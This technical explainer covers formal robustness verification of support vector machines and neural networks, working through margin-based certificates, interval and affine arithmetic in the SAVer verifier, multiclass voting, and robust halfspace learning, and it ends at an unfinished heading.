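# Support vector machines, neural networks and formal proof: which classifiers can be shown to be safe

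## What is to be proved, and how the two kinds of classifier are built

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as an image or a set of sensor readings, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its rule is usually not written by hand but fitted by a training algorithm to examples that people have already labelled, and it may consist of a handful of numbers or many millions. Two common kinds are the support vector machine (SVM), which decides by a weighted sum over stored training examples, and the neural network, which passes the input through layers of learned weights.

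Formal methods use logic and mathematics to guarantee that software behaves correctly. Aircraft makers already rely on them. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes a tool that checks avionics programs of a few million lines for run-time errors and raises very few false alarms. The verification of learned classifiers is much newer, and most of it deals with neural networks. A classifier that is easier to explain is not necessarily easier to prove things about, though people often infer both advantages from the SVM's simpler formula.

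### The support vector machine

For an input x made up of n numbers, a linear SVM computes

C(x) = sign(w·x − b)

where w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and the answer is one of two classes, +1 or −1. The number inside the brackets is the score. Inputs with a score of exactly zero form a hyperplane (a line when n = 2, a plane when n = 3), and the class depends only on which side of it the input lies. Many hyperplanes may separate the training examples. SVM training picks the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the closest examples on either side.

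Training gives each example i a weight αᵢ ≥ 0, and most weights are zero. The examples with non-zero weights are the support vectors, and w is their weighted sum, Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where yᵢ is the class (+1 or −1) of example i. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended the method to data that no hyperplane separates, by letting some examples fall on the wrong side with a penalty for each.

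A flat boundary is often too crude. The remedy is to replace the dot product with a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two inputs are:

C(x) = sign(Σ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) − b)

Three kernels cover most uses:

- linear: k(x, y) = x·y
- polynomial: k(x, y) = (x·y + c)^d, often with d = 2 or 3
- Gaussian, also known as RBF: k(x, y) = e^(−γ‖x − y‖²), with γ > 0, which is 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart

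Each of these kernels equals an ordinary dot product taken after mapping the inputs into some other space, usually a far larger one. Burges calculates in a 1998 tutorial on SVMs that, for images of 16 × 16 pixels, this space has 183,181,376 dimensions if the kernel is a polynomial of degree 4 without the constant c. The classifier never has to compute in that space, because evaluating k takes little more work than a dot product of the original 256 numbers. But the boundary is flat only in the larger space. It can bend in complicated ways in the input space, where any guarantee about inputs has to be proved.

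Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, four support vectors and the kernel (x·y)². With the signs yᵢ folded into the weights, and the weights rounded, the score is

0.000536(8x₁ + 7x₂)² − 0.00378(10x₁ − 4x₂)² − 0.000923(8x₁ + x₂)² + 0.00417(9x₁ − 5x₂)² + 3.33

The support vectors are (8, 7), (10, −4), (8, 1) and (9, −5). The score at the point (5, 1) is about 1.64, so its class is +1.

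### The neural network, and where the two overlap

A ReLU network with one hidden layer and two classes computes

C(x) = sign(Σ vⱼ max(0, uⱼ·x + cⱼ) − b)

Each hidden unit j computes a weighted sum of the inputs, using its own weights uⱼ and offset cⱼ. It replaces a negative sum with zero, then multiplies the result by an output weight vⱼ. The function that replaces negative values with zero, max(0, z), is called the "rectified linear unit", or ReLU. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one such layer into the next.

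A hidden unit is therefore either off and contributes nothing, or on and contributes a linear function. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear classifier, sign(w·x − b), with its own w and b. A proof about a set of inputs has to account for every pattern that occurs in the set, which is difficult because there can be so many. With 300 hidden units there are 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, more than 10⁹⁰, although far fewer occur in practice, especially among inputs that lie close together.

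Comparing the two score formulas shows that the kernel SVM is also a network with one hidden layer. Its hidden units are the support vectors. Unit i computes k(xᵢ, x), its output weight is αᵢyᵢ, and the output unit adds everything up and takes the sign. The toy SVM above has four hidden units, each taking a dot product and squaring it. Cortes and Vapnik described their invention this way when they introduced it. They named it a support-vector network, drew it as one, and considered it as powerful and universal as neural networks. Burges adds a fourth kernel, tanh(κx·y − δ), which gives an older type of neural network, except that training the SVM also determines the number of hidden units.

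The size of the network depends on what counts as a unit. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023) allows only ordinary units, which apply a fixed function to a single weighted sum. Linear and polynomial SVMs then still need only one hidden layer, but a Gaussian SVM needs two, because a squared distance is not a function of one weighted sum. The first layer subtracts each coordinate of each support vector from the input and squares the difference. The second adds up the squares for each support vector and takes the exponential. With m support vectors and n inputs, the first layer has mn units, so a Gaussian SVM with 1,000 support vectors and images of 28 × 28 pixels would need 784,000 units in that layer.

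Some very wide neural networks can also be analysed as SVMs. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) derives a kernel from neural networks that take graphs as input. As the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, the network's predictions become those of an SVM with that kernel, so a guarantee for the SVM also holds for the infinitely wide network. If the network's narrowest layer has h units, its output differs from the SVM's by an amount of order (ln h)/√h, with a probability that approaches 1 as h grows.

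An SVM still differs from a neural network in that its hidden weights are training examples, whereas a neural network's can take any value. SVM training is also a convex problem, so every local optimum is a global one, while neural network training usually has many local minima. The shape of the hidden unit probably matters more than either difference for proofs about the finished classifier. A ReLU unit is made of two straight pieces, but a polynomial or Gaussian unit is curved, so a method that works through the straight pieces one at a time can't be used on a Gaussian SVM.

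### Local robustness

Both kinds of classifier can fail in a way that ordinary accuracy figures do not reveal. Someone makes a small change to an input, perhaps too small for a person to notice, and the class flips. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. Local robustness is the absence of such examples near a given input. Take a classifier C, an input x and a region P(x) of inputs around x. Then C is robust at x if

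C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ in P(x)

The usual region contains every input within a chosen distance δ of x. Under L∞ distance, each coordinate may shift independently by up to δ, so the region is a box. Under L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, it is a ball.

In the toy example, take the point (5, 1) and δ = 1 in L∞ distance. The region is the square with x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 0 and 2. Multiplying out the four squares in the score leaves approximately

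−0.0650x₁² − 0.0276x₁x₂ + 0.0691x₂² + 3.33

Within the square, this expression decreases as x₁ increases, so its minimum lies on the edge x₁ = 6. Along that edge it is a parabola in x₂ with its minimum near x₂ = 1.2, where the score is about 0.89. This is positive, and the error from rounding the weights is far too small to change its sign. The classifier therefore assigns every point in the square to class +1, so it is robust at (5, 1).

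Testing only the four corners of the square would have given a lowest score of about 0.93, at (6, 2), and missed the lower value in the middle of the edge. The miss is harmless here, but with a slightly different constant term, all four corners would pass while part of that edge belonged to the other class. Testing more points doesn't help much as the number of inputs grows. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, so the box around it has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, roughly 10²³⁶, in addition to all the points between them.

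*Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications* (Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann, 2008) illustrates the same gap on a larger scale with an SVM that performs acceptably on the available data but whose decision changes arbitrarily in a region with no data. A test set drawn from the same source would be unlikely to expose this.

Local robustness requires only that the label stay the same, so a classifier that outputs +1 for everything is perfectly robust, even where that label is wrong. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which they have also proved robustness at a stated distance. Another kind of property is that a controller never issues a certain command anywhere in a large region of inputs. Like local robustness, it must hold for every input in the region concerned.

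### Sound and complete verifiers

Liu and colleagues restate robustness as a minimisation problem. They multiply the score at each point in the region by the class that the classifier gives to x, so that a positive product means "same class", and look for the smallest product. If it is above zero, the classifier is robust at x. An attack searches the region for bad points, and the lowest product it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, since a lower one may exist elsewhere. A failed attack therefore does not prove robustness, and a different attack may still succeed. A verifier computes a lower bound on the true minimum, and if that bound is positive, no attack can succeed within the region.

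A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. This is the minimum requirement, and even a program that always returned "don't know" would meet it. Under Ranzato and Zanella's definition, a sound verifier may decline to settle a case, but any class it gives for a region must be the right one for every input in that region. If such a verifier proves robustness for 90 of 100 test images, the classifier is robust on at least 90. The other ten may be vulnerable, or the lower limit may have been too loose to prove them robust.

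Given enough time, a complete verifier always settles whether the property holds, so if it fails to prove robustness, the region really does contain inputs that the classifier assigns to different classes. Completeness takes a lot of computation. Urban and Miné explain that no algorithm can decide correctness for every program, so each tool has to give up full automation, generality or completeness. Trained classifiers are a much narrower target than software in general, and complete verifiers exist for some types. Even then, the guarantee covers only the mathematical model of the program. Urban and Miné note that a tool may be sound for idealised arithmetic on real numbers but not for the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

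### The quarrel over whether an SVM is a black box

None of these definitions depends on whether anyone understands the classifier. Researchers writing about SVMs and safety have nonetheless tended to treat understanding and proof as one subject, and they disagree sharply about how to categorize SVMs.

Nusser's doctoral thesis, *Robust Learning in Safety-Related Domains* (2009), which deals with problems such as when to fire an airbag, gives the pessimistic view. It reached a wider audience through *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. In the passages the post quotes, Nusser groups SVMs with neural networks as methods that predict well but are "usually hard to interpret", and lists rule systems, decision trees and linear models as the interpretable alternatives. (A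 linear SVM belongs to both groups, because it is a linear model.) According to Nusser, safety engineers distrust black boxes because nobody can feasibly prove that they will perform well on all possible inputs.

Nusser's remedy is to replace one model of many inputs with an ensemble of small ones, each restricted to two or three inputs, so that an expert can plot every submodel and look for odd behaviour. In the 2008 paper by Nusser and colleagues, the submodels are SVMs with Gaussian kernels, a type of model that the thesis describes as "hard to interpret". These SVMs are interpretable because they have so few inputs. On an artificial data set with three inputs, the first submodel uses two of them and misclassifies 53 of the 150 examples of one class; adding a second submodel, on another pair of inputs, reduces the number to four.

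Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, says that SVMs, like neural networks, have considerable difficulty producing explanations. Rule extraction tries to solve this by building a readable substitute for the classifier. One method is to let the trained SVM label a set of inputs and then train a decision tree on those labels. Diederich applied it to SVMs that classified 914 business news articles from the Persian Gulf. For an SVM that recognised one author's work, the tree yielded seven rules with 17 conditions in total, all based on the frequency of nine words or word stems. The results for an SVM that recognised a topic were less readable and included one rule with eleven conditions. Bologna (2024), which presents a newer rule-extraction algorithm, still describes both SVMs and neural networks as black boxes.

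Others consider the same formula transparent. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, gives SVMs four points out of five for interpretability. It rates the linear form highest and argues that one can follow the influence of individual data points even with a nonlinear kernel. One can, in the sense that each term in the sum belongs to one training example. But Diederich's argument seems stronger on whether a sum of several thousand such terms explains anything to a person.

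Researchers who set out to prove things about SVMs were more interested in formulas than in readers. Ranzato and Zanella knew of no earlier formal technique for certifying the robustness of SVMs, and built one by adapting an approach developed for neural networks. Liu and colleagues credit SVMs with a simpler structure and a more solid mathematical foundation than neural networks. But much of that foundation concerns training and how well the result generalises to new data, and doesn't establish how low the score can go within a given box. For the proof, they rewrite the SVM as a feedforward network and apply a method designed for deep networks, and this general method makes little visible use of the SVM's simplicity.

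### Understanding and proof

This dispute involves two separate questions, whether a person can understand the model and whether someone can prove a property of it. Nusser infers the second from the first, arguing that because the submodels are interpretable, one can guarantee that the learned solution is correct. The inference is reasonable with two inputs and a good plot, since the expert can see practically the whole decision boundary. However, the expert is still judging by eye, and cannot inspect the boundary this way with 784 inputs.

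Rule extraction shows that a readable account of a classifier may not support a proof about it. The seven authorship rules are easy to read, but the decision tree behind them disagreed with the SVM on 2.3% of the articles used to build the tree, so a theorem about the rules would not be a theorem about the SVM. Diederich says that extraction algorithms do not prove that a system meets a specification, and that at best they get half-way there, by giving engineers something to compare with the specification. Conversely, a verifier can certify a network whose weights nobody can interpret, because it needs only the network's exact formula and a way to bound it.

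Understanding is still needed, because somebody has to decide what to prove. MIRI quotes an older warning that a formal guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions of use. Some explanations are also proofs. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) describes one type, a set of input features that guarantees the prediction as long as their values stay the same, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. For a linear SVM, a computer can find such a set in polynomial time.

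To judge whether a proof depends on the form of the classifier, one has to ask what property it establishes, what method it uses, how many inputs the classifier takes, and what made the proof possible. Robustness around one image is a far weaker result than a rule that holds for all possible input values. The method may be algebra, abstract interpretation (running the computation on whole sets of inputs at once) or branch and bound (splitting the problem into cases until each is easy to settle), and the number of inputs largely determines which of these is practical. The last question is the hardest to answer, because a proof credited to the model class may instead have been made possible by a small number of inputs, a network trained with the proof in mind, or a problem chosen for its symmetry.

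## A linear SVM: an exact guarantee at any number of inputs

For a linear SVM, proving local robustness takes a single division. When the input moves from x to x + δ, the score w·x − b changes by exactly w·δ, regardless of x. The only remaining step is to find how far w·δ can move the score towards zero when δ has a limited size.

Under L2 distance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the answer: the size of w·δ is at most ‖w‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ = √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). Under L∞ distance, no coordinate moves by more than some amount r, so w·δ is at most r times ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. Every measure of distance has a partner of this kind, the dual norm, which is the largest value that w·δ can reach when δ has length 1. The class therefore cannot change as long as δ is shorter than

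- |w·x − b| / ‖w‖₂ under L2 distance
- |w·x − b| / ‖w‖₁ under L∞ distance

No larger radius can be guaranteed, because a perturbation of exactly this size can bring the score to zero. Suppose the score s is positive. Under L2 distance, the perturbation δ = −sw/‖w‖₂² has length s/‖w‖₂ and satisfies w·δ = −s, so the new score is zero and any further step in the same direction flips the class. Under L∞ distance, subtracting s/‖w‖₁ from every coordinate with a positive weight and adding it to every coordinate with a negative weight also brings the score to zero. This geometry predates the interest in adversarial examples. In *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, Mangasarian (1997) used an explicit formula for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm, in order to choose planes that lie close to the points they misclassify.

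Ranzato and Zanella also get an exact answer, using interval arithmetic. They replace each input coordinate with its range, compute the range of the score, and prove that this method is a complete verifier for a two-class linear SVM. The support vectors must first be combined into w, because computing their intervals separately can make the range too wide. If one support vector contributes 3x₁ and another −2x₁, with x₁ between 0 and 1, separate intervals give a range from −2 to 3, although the sum is x₁ and stays between 0 and 1. Intervals can also account for input limits, such as black pixels that can't get any darker. These limits can make the true safe distance larger than the formula's. Rounding errors can still invalidate the certificate.

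The derivation uses only w and b, however they were found, so the formula holds for every linear classifier. This includes logistic regression, which fits the same kind of score with a different loss function. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derive the formula as the case where their general theorem about differentiable classifiers is exact, and they train the models in their experiments with the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression. The formula also holds for a ReLU network if the ball around x stays inside a region where no hidden unit switches on or off.

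### What the guarantee is worth as inputs are added

Suppose a linear SVM for images of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 weights, each +0.1 or −0.1, and gives an image a score of 1.4. The L2 norm of w is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, so the L2 radius is 1.4/2.8 = 0.5. The L1 norm is 78.4, so the L∞ radius is about 0.018. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, every pixel can shift by four levels at once without changing the class.

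An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 inputs. If the score stays at 1.4, the L2 norm of w stays at 2.8 and all weights are equal in size, each weight is about ±0.0072. The L2 radius is still 0.5, but the L1 norm rises to about 1,086 and the L∞ radius falls to about 0.0013, a third of one level. The proof is still correct and still takes one pass over the weights, but ordinary image files store only whole levels, so the certified box contains no such file except the original.

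The number of inputs, n, limits the gap between the two radii to a factor of √n, and the weights and the score determine everything else. The L1 norm of w lies between its L2 norm and √n times its L2 norm, and it reaches the upper limit in the worst case, when all the weights are the same size. If one weight were 2.8 and all the others zero, both radii would be 0.5 at any number of inputs. Now suppose someone enlarges the 28 × 28 images to the bigger format by copying each pixel 192 times, and divides each weight evenly among the copies. The score and the L1 norm stay the same, so the L∞ radius remains 0.018, while the L2 radius grows from 0.5 to about 6.9.

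### Margin as robustness

SVM training affects the size of the certified radii. If a hyperplane separates the training examples, each example's certified L2 radius is its distance to the hyperplane, |w·x − b|/‖w‖₂. The margin is the smallest of these radii, and training chooses the separating hyperplane that maximizes it.

When no hyperplane separates the data, SVM training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b)), which is zero for an example well on the correct side and grows linearly as the example moves toward the wrong side. Training minimises the sum of these losses plus a penalty c‖w‖. The usual penalty is the square of the norm, which only changes the appropriate value of c. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that this is the same problem as minimising the worst total loss an opponent could cause by moving the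 training examples, if the lengths of all the moves add up to at most c.

The proof is short. Moving example i by δᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖ times the length of δᵢ, so the opponent can add at most c‖w‖ in total. The opponent can always reach this bound. Since the data are not separable, at least one example is on the wrong side, where its loss is already positive, and moving it in the worst direction raises that loss by ‖w‖ times the distance moved. Using the whole budget on that example therefore adds exactly c‖w‖.

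This is weaker than a certificate, because c limits the total movement of all the training examples together. If the opponent could move each of m examples by c, the total could reach mc and the penalty could be up to m times as large, which Xu and colleagues consider far too conservative. So training an SVM with penalty c‖w‖ doesn't guarantee a radius of c around each training example or around a new image. Somebody still has to compute the new image's radius.

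The theorem is more useful for choosing a penalty. The penalty has to use the dual of the norm that measures changes to the input. Standard SVMs penalise ‖w‖₂, which protects against changes that are small in L2 distance. Protecting against changes that are small in L∞ distance requires penalising ‖w‖₁ instead, because the L∞ radius has ‖w‖₁ in its denominator. In the example with 150,528 inputs, ‖w‖₂ had not changed, so a standard penalty would not have reflected the problem.

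Xu and colleagues extend the equivalence to kernel SVMs, but the opponent then moves points in the kernel's larger space instead of changing pixels. With a Gaussian kernel, the training data are always separable in that space, and the equality weakens to an upper bound on the damage the opponent can do.

### More than two classes

With ten digits to tell apart, the guarantee depends on how the classifier combines its linear scores. The simplest arrangement gives each class j its own weights wⱼ and picks the class with the highest score wⱼ·x. The winning class c stays ahead of class j as long as (w_c − wⱼ)·x is positive, and this difference is itself a linear score. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore get an exact radius here as well. It is the smallest value, over all the other classes j, of

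(w_c − wⱼ)·x / ‖w_c − wⱼ‖

with the dual norm in the denominator. Ten classes need nine divisions.

SVM software often works differently. Scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library that Ranzato and Zanella used for their experiments, trains a separate SVM for each pair of classes, so ten digits need 45. Each SVM casts one vote, and the class with the most votes wins. Ranzato and Zanella show that knowing exactly which results each SVM can give in a region is not enough to determine the outcome of the vote. Their example has five classes, ten pairwise classifiers and a region containing only two inputs, x and x′. The last column gives the range of votes we can infer by considering each classifier's results in the region separately.

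| Class | Votes at x | Votes at x′ | Range from separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 to 4 |

Class 1 wins at both inputs, so the classifier is robust. But a verifier that uses only the last column cannot rule out an input where class 5 gets four votes and class 1 gets two. No such input exists, because class 5 beats classes 1 and 2 only at x, and classes 3 and 4 only at x′. The verifier lost that information by treating the pairs separately.

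A second example uses the "one-versus-rest" scheme, which trains one SVM per class and picks the class with the highest score. The scores for classes 1, 2 and 3 are 3, −1 and 2 at one input and 1, −1 and 0.5 at the other. Class 1 has the highest score at both inputs, but its lowest score, 1, is below class 3's highest score, 2, so separate ranges again fail to prove robustness. Ranzato and Zanella call this loss of precision unavoidable. That seems too strong when the scores are linear, because a verifier can subtract the scores before bounding them, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's rule. Class 1's score minus class 3's is 1 at the first input and 0.5 at the second, so the difference stays positive.

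Subtraction does not work for the voting scheme, because a count of votes is not a linear function of the input. If one class wins all of its own pairs throughout the region, no other class can match its total, so the smallest radius among those pairs is a valid certificate. This certificate is not available for class 1 in the table, which never wins more than three of its four pairs. A complete method would have to work out which pairwise results can occur together at a single input. With 45 pairs there are 2⁴⁵ conceivable combinations, about 35 trillion, so the verifier would have to split cases much as it does for the on and off units of a ReLU network. Ranzato and Zanella leave a complete method to future work.

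### Learning a robust halfspace from unreliable labels

So far we have taken the weights as given. Finding good ones is much harder when some of the training labels are wrong. Learning theorists call a linear classifier a halfspace, and look for algorithms whose error rate is within ε of the best halfspace's, whatever caused the wrong labels. Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, recall that this task is NP-hard without assumptions about the inputs. According to *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026), even doing slightly better than chance is intractable without such assumptions. SVM training avoids this difficulty by minimising the hinge loss instead of the number of errors.

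Theorists therefore assume that the inputs follow some well-behaved distribution. If it is a standard Gaussian, at most a fraction of about 0.8r of the inputs lie within L2 distance r of any given hyperplane, because only the position along w matters. At least 92% of inputs then have a certified radius above 0.1, whether there are ten inputs or a million. (This is a small distance, since a typical Gaussian point with 784 coordinates is about 28 from the origin.)

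The standard algorithm for the task fits a polynomial to the data and takes its sign. The resulting classifier's accuracy is provably close to that of the best halfspace, but it may lack the halfspace's robustness. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives the example of a product of 1/ε² coordinates, a kind of polynomial that the algorithm could return. For ε = 0.1 the product has 100 factors, and the label flips when any one of them changes sign. About 55% of Gaussian inputs are within 0.01 of a different label, compared with at most 0.8% for a halfspace.

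To fix this, Lange and Vasilyan first fit the polynomial under extra constraints on how often random noise changes the label. They then turn it into a classifier by applying different thresholds in different parts of the input space. Finally, they try random changes around each input and flip its label if too many of them lead to the other class. The resulting classifier has an error rate within O(ε) of the best halfspace's, and the fraction of inputs within distance r of a point it labels differently is O(r + ε). The theorem requires a centred, log-concave distribution (roughly, one with a single peak, like a Gaussian) with equal variance in every direction and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

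Both the running time and the number of training examples grow with the number of inputs n like n^(1/ε²), with further logarithmic factors in the exponent, and the theorem applies only if ε is at least n^(−1/7). For 784 inputs that means an ε of at least 0.39, which is hardly useful when guessing already gets half the labels right. An ε of 0.1 requires at least ten million inputs, at which point n^(1/ε²) is 10⁷⁰⁰, far too large for anyone to run the algorithm. The result is of theoretical interest because robustness adds little to the running time and training examples that accurate learning already requires.

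The classifier it produces is not a halfspace, so the simple division cannot certify it. Lange and Vasilyan give a separate check that never accepts an input with a differently labelled point within r. If the classifier came from their algorithm, the check accepts all but a fraction O(r + ε) of inputs. An efficient deterministic version depends on P = BPP, the assumption that every efficient randomised algorithm has an efficient deterministic counterpart.

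For Gaussian inputs, Tikhonov and Vasilyan's algorithm returns an actual halfspace, so the closed-form certificate applies directly. The algorithm uses a polynomial only to find the few directions that matter, then searches among the halfspaces in those directions. Its running time is n^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5), and the dependence on n is essentially the best possible for a broad class of algorithms.

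Robust learning is also possible when the target is not linear. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026), which also assumes Gaussian inputs, gives an algorithm that competes with the best classifier of any form for which at most a fraction Kr of inputs lie within r of the boundary, for every r. Balls meet this condition with a constant K, and intersections of m halfspaces meet it with K of order √(log m). The earlier correction step would fail here because it would erase a class that occupies only a thin band between two parallel hyperplanes. Its replacement, which OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed, gives the polynomial one extra input, a. Training then pushes the polynomial's values at a = −r and a = r to bracket, for nearly all x, every value that it takes within distance r of x. At most a fraction O(Kr) of inputs lie within r of a point that the learned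 classifier labels differently, and the running time is about n^(K²/ε⁴), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

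## Polynomial and Gaussian-kernel SVMs reading handwritten digits

The division that certifies a linear SVM does not work with a polynomial or Gaussian kernel, because the effect of a change δ on the score depends on the input it starts from. Finding the lowest score in a square took some calculus even for the toy SVM with the kernel (x·y)², which had only two inputs. For images of 784 pixels, Ranzato and Zanella wrote SAVer, a program of about 2,500 lines of C that finds a safe lower limit on the score, not the exact minimum. In 2021 Urban and Miné knew of no other verifier for SVMs.

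SAVer uses abstract interpretation. For each step of the calculation, it computes a range certain to contain every value the step could produce, and it proves robustness if the range of the final score lies entirely on one side of zero.

### Why intervals are not enough

The simplest way to describe a set of images is to give each pixel an interval. SAVer adds two intervals by adding their lower ends and their upper ends, and multiplies them by taking the smallest and largest of the four products of their ends. The exponential function always increases, so SAVer can apply it to each end separately. For a polynomial kernel, it computes an interval for xᵢ·x + c and raises it to the power d by repeated multiplication. For a Gaussian kernel, it computes an interval for the squared distance to the support vector, multiplies by −γ and takes the exponential. With either kernel, it then weights the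 results and adds them up over all the support vectors.

Each of these operations is exact on its own, but a chain of them is not. As with a linear SVM whose support vectors have not been combined, interval arithmetic treats repeated appearances of an input as if they could have different values. For example, if x lies in [−c, c], then x − x comes out as [−2c, 2c] instead of 0. This error, called the dependency problem, is severe for kernel SVMs because every pixel appears in the formula once for each support vector.

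In the toy example, the region is the square of L∞ radius 1 around (5, 1). The dot products with the four support vectors lie in [32, 62], [32, 60], [32, 50] and [26, 54]. Squaring these, applying the weights (which already include the class signs) and adding the constant gives a score between −9.23 and 12.74. Because this range includes zero, it doesn't prove that the class stays the same across the region, although the true range, about 0.89 to 2.35, is entirely positive. The lower bound is too low because it combines a first dot product of 32, which occurs only at x₁ = 4, with a second of 60, which occurs only at x₁ = 6.

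The same thing happens with a Gaussian kernel. Suppose γ = 0.01, every pixel may change by 0.03, and the absolute pixel differences between the image and each support vector add up to 100. The squared distance to a support vector can then change by 6 or 7, which changes the kernel value by about 6%. If the support vectors of one class contribute 50 to the score and those of the other class subtract 49, the score is 1. With interval arithmetic, the first total can fall to about 47 while the second rises to about 52, so the lower limit on the score is about −5. But a darker pixel moves the image towards some support vectors of both classes and away from others, so most of the changes cancel.

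### Affine forms

Affine forms preserve that cancellation. An affine form is an expression a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + aₙεₙ, in which each ε is an unknown number between −1 and 1 tied to one input. In the toy example, x₁ = 5 + ε₁ and x₂ = 1 + ε₂. Sums of affine forms are exact, and x − x is 0.

Squares still need an approximation. For the first support vector,

(8x₁ + 7x₂)² = (47 + 8ε₁ + 7ε₂)² = 2209 + 752ε₁ + 658ε₂ + (8ε₁ + 7ε₂)²

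The last term is not linear, but it always lies between 0 and 225, so 112.5 + 112.5ε′ covers it, where ε′ is a new unknown between −1 and 1. Ordinary affine arithmetic would add one such unknown for every support vector, so an SVM with 10,000 support vectors would have 10,000 extra terms. Ranzato and Zanella instead use reduced affine forms, which pool all the nonlinear errors in a single term, εᵣ. Pooled errors can no longer cancel each other, but the linear terms, which are usually larger, still cancel. SAVer approximates the exponential in a Gaussian kernel with the straight line that has the smallest maximum error over the relevant range, and adds that error to the pooled term.

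In the toy example, the four support vectors contribute 0.40, −3.48, −0.61 and 3.00 to the coefficient of ε₁, which nearly cancel. The final form is

1.635 − 0.681ε₁ + 0.001ε₂ + 0.753εᵣ

so the score lies between 0.20 and 3.07, which proves that the SVM is robust at (5, 1). The published calculation contains a slip. It takes the smallest value of each squared remainder at a corner of the square, which gives 1 for the first support vector, but (8ε₁ + 7ε₂)² falls to 0 in the interior. The corrected range is about 0.13 to 3.25, so the conclusion stands.

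Affine forms are not always tighter than intervals. For the score (1 + 2x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(2 + x₁ + x₂)², with both inputs between −1 and 1, intervals give [−4, 16]. The paper gives [−6, 14] for affine forms, which is wrong because the score at (1, −1) is 15. The calculation subtracts one pooled error from the other when it should add them. Adding them gives [−7, 15], which has a tighter upper limit than the intervals but a looser lower limit. The slip is in a hand-worked example and is not evidence of a bug in the program. Because neither method is always tighter, SAVer runs both and keeps the tighter limit at each end. It also rounds outwards to allow for floating-point error.

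With N support vectors, n inputs and a polynomial kernel of degree d, the affine calculation takes time proportional to dNn log n, or Nn log n for a Gaussian kernel. Ranzato and Zanella give the time for interval calculations with polynomial kernels as dN, but this leaves out the dot products, which take another Nn steps. Either way, the time grows in proportion to the number of support vectors and barely faster than the number of pixels.

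For a linear SVM, SAVer first combines all the support vectors into a single vector w. The same can be done for a degree-2 kernel by multiplying out the squares, but SAVer does not do this. In the toy example, the combined formula is −0.0650x₁² − 0.0276x₁x₂ + 0.0691x₂² + 3.33, and plain intervals then give a score between about 0.66 and 2.57, which is a better proof than the affine one and uses simpler arithmetic. For 784 pixels the combined formula has 307,720 squares and products, which is manageable. But a polynomial of degree 9 would have more than 10²⁰ terms, and a Gaussian kernel has no finite expansion.

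### What SAVer proved about the digits

Ranzato and Zanella tested SAVer on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains ten kinds of clothing and accessories. Each dataset has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, all 28 × 28 greyscale. They trained SVMs with linear, Gaussian and polynomial kernels (degrees 2, 3 and 9) on subsets ranging from the first 1,000 training images to all 60,000. Before verification they removed the test images that each SVM misclassified, which made up about 3% to 7% of the MNIST test set. The percentages they report are therefore shares of the correctly classified images, and certified accuracy over the whole test set is somewhat lower.

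The Gaussian SVM had the highest share of images with a successful proof. Affine forms produced far more proofs than intervals alone. Intervals took a few milliseconds per image and affine forms took at most half a second, so even the slowest SVM needed less than an hour and a half for the full test set.

SVMs trained on more images were harder to prove robust. Ranzato and Zanella attribute this to overfitting, which would make the SVM more sensitive to small changes. They may be right, but a larger training set also usually leaves more support vectors, and each one adds to the pooled error and loosens the bound. This could reduce the number of proofs even if the SVMs were equally robust. Attacking the unproved images would help to separate the two explanations.

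They also ran SAVer on the misclassified images to see whether the SVM gave the same wrong answer throughout the region. SAVer could prove this much less often than it could prove robustness for correctly classified images, as one would expect if most mistakes lie close to a boundary between classes.

Another test let an attacker repaint a frame around the edge of the image in any shades from black to white. A frame two pixels wide covers 208 of the 784 pixels. The set of possible images is still a box, so SAVer can use the same method. The same calculation could also prove fairness, using a box in which only a sensitive attribute varies. SAVer proved robustness to repainted frames more often for digits than for clothing, because the border of a digit image is mostly blank.

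### The comparison with DeepPoly

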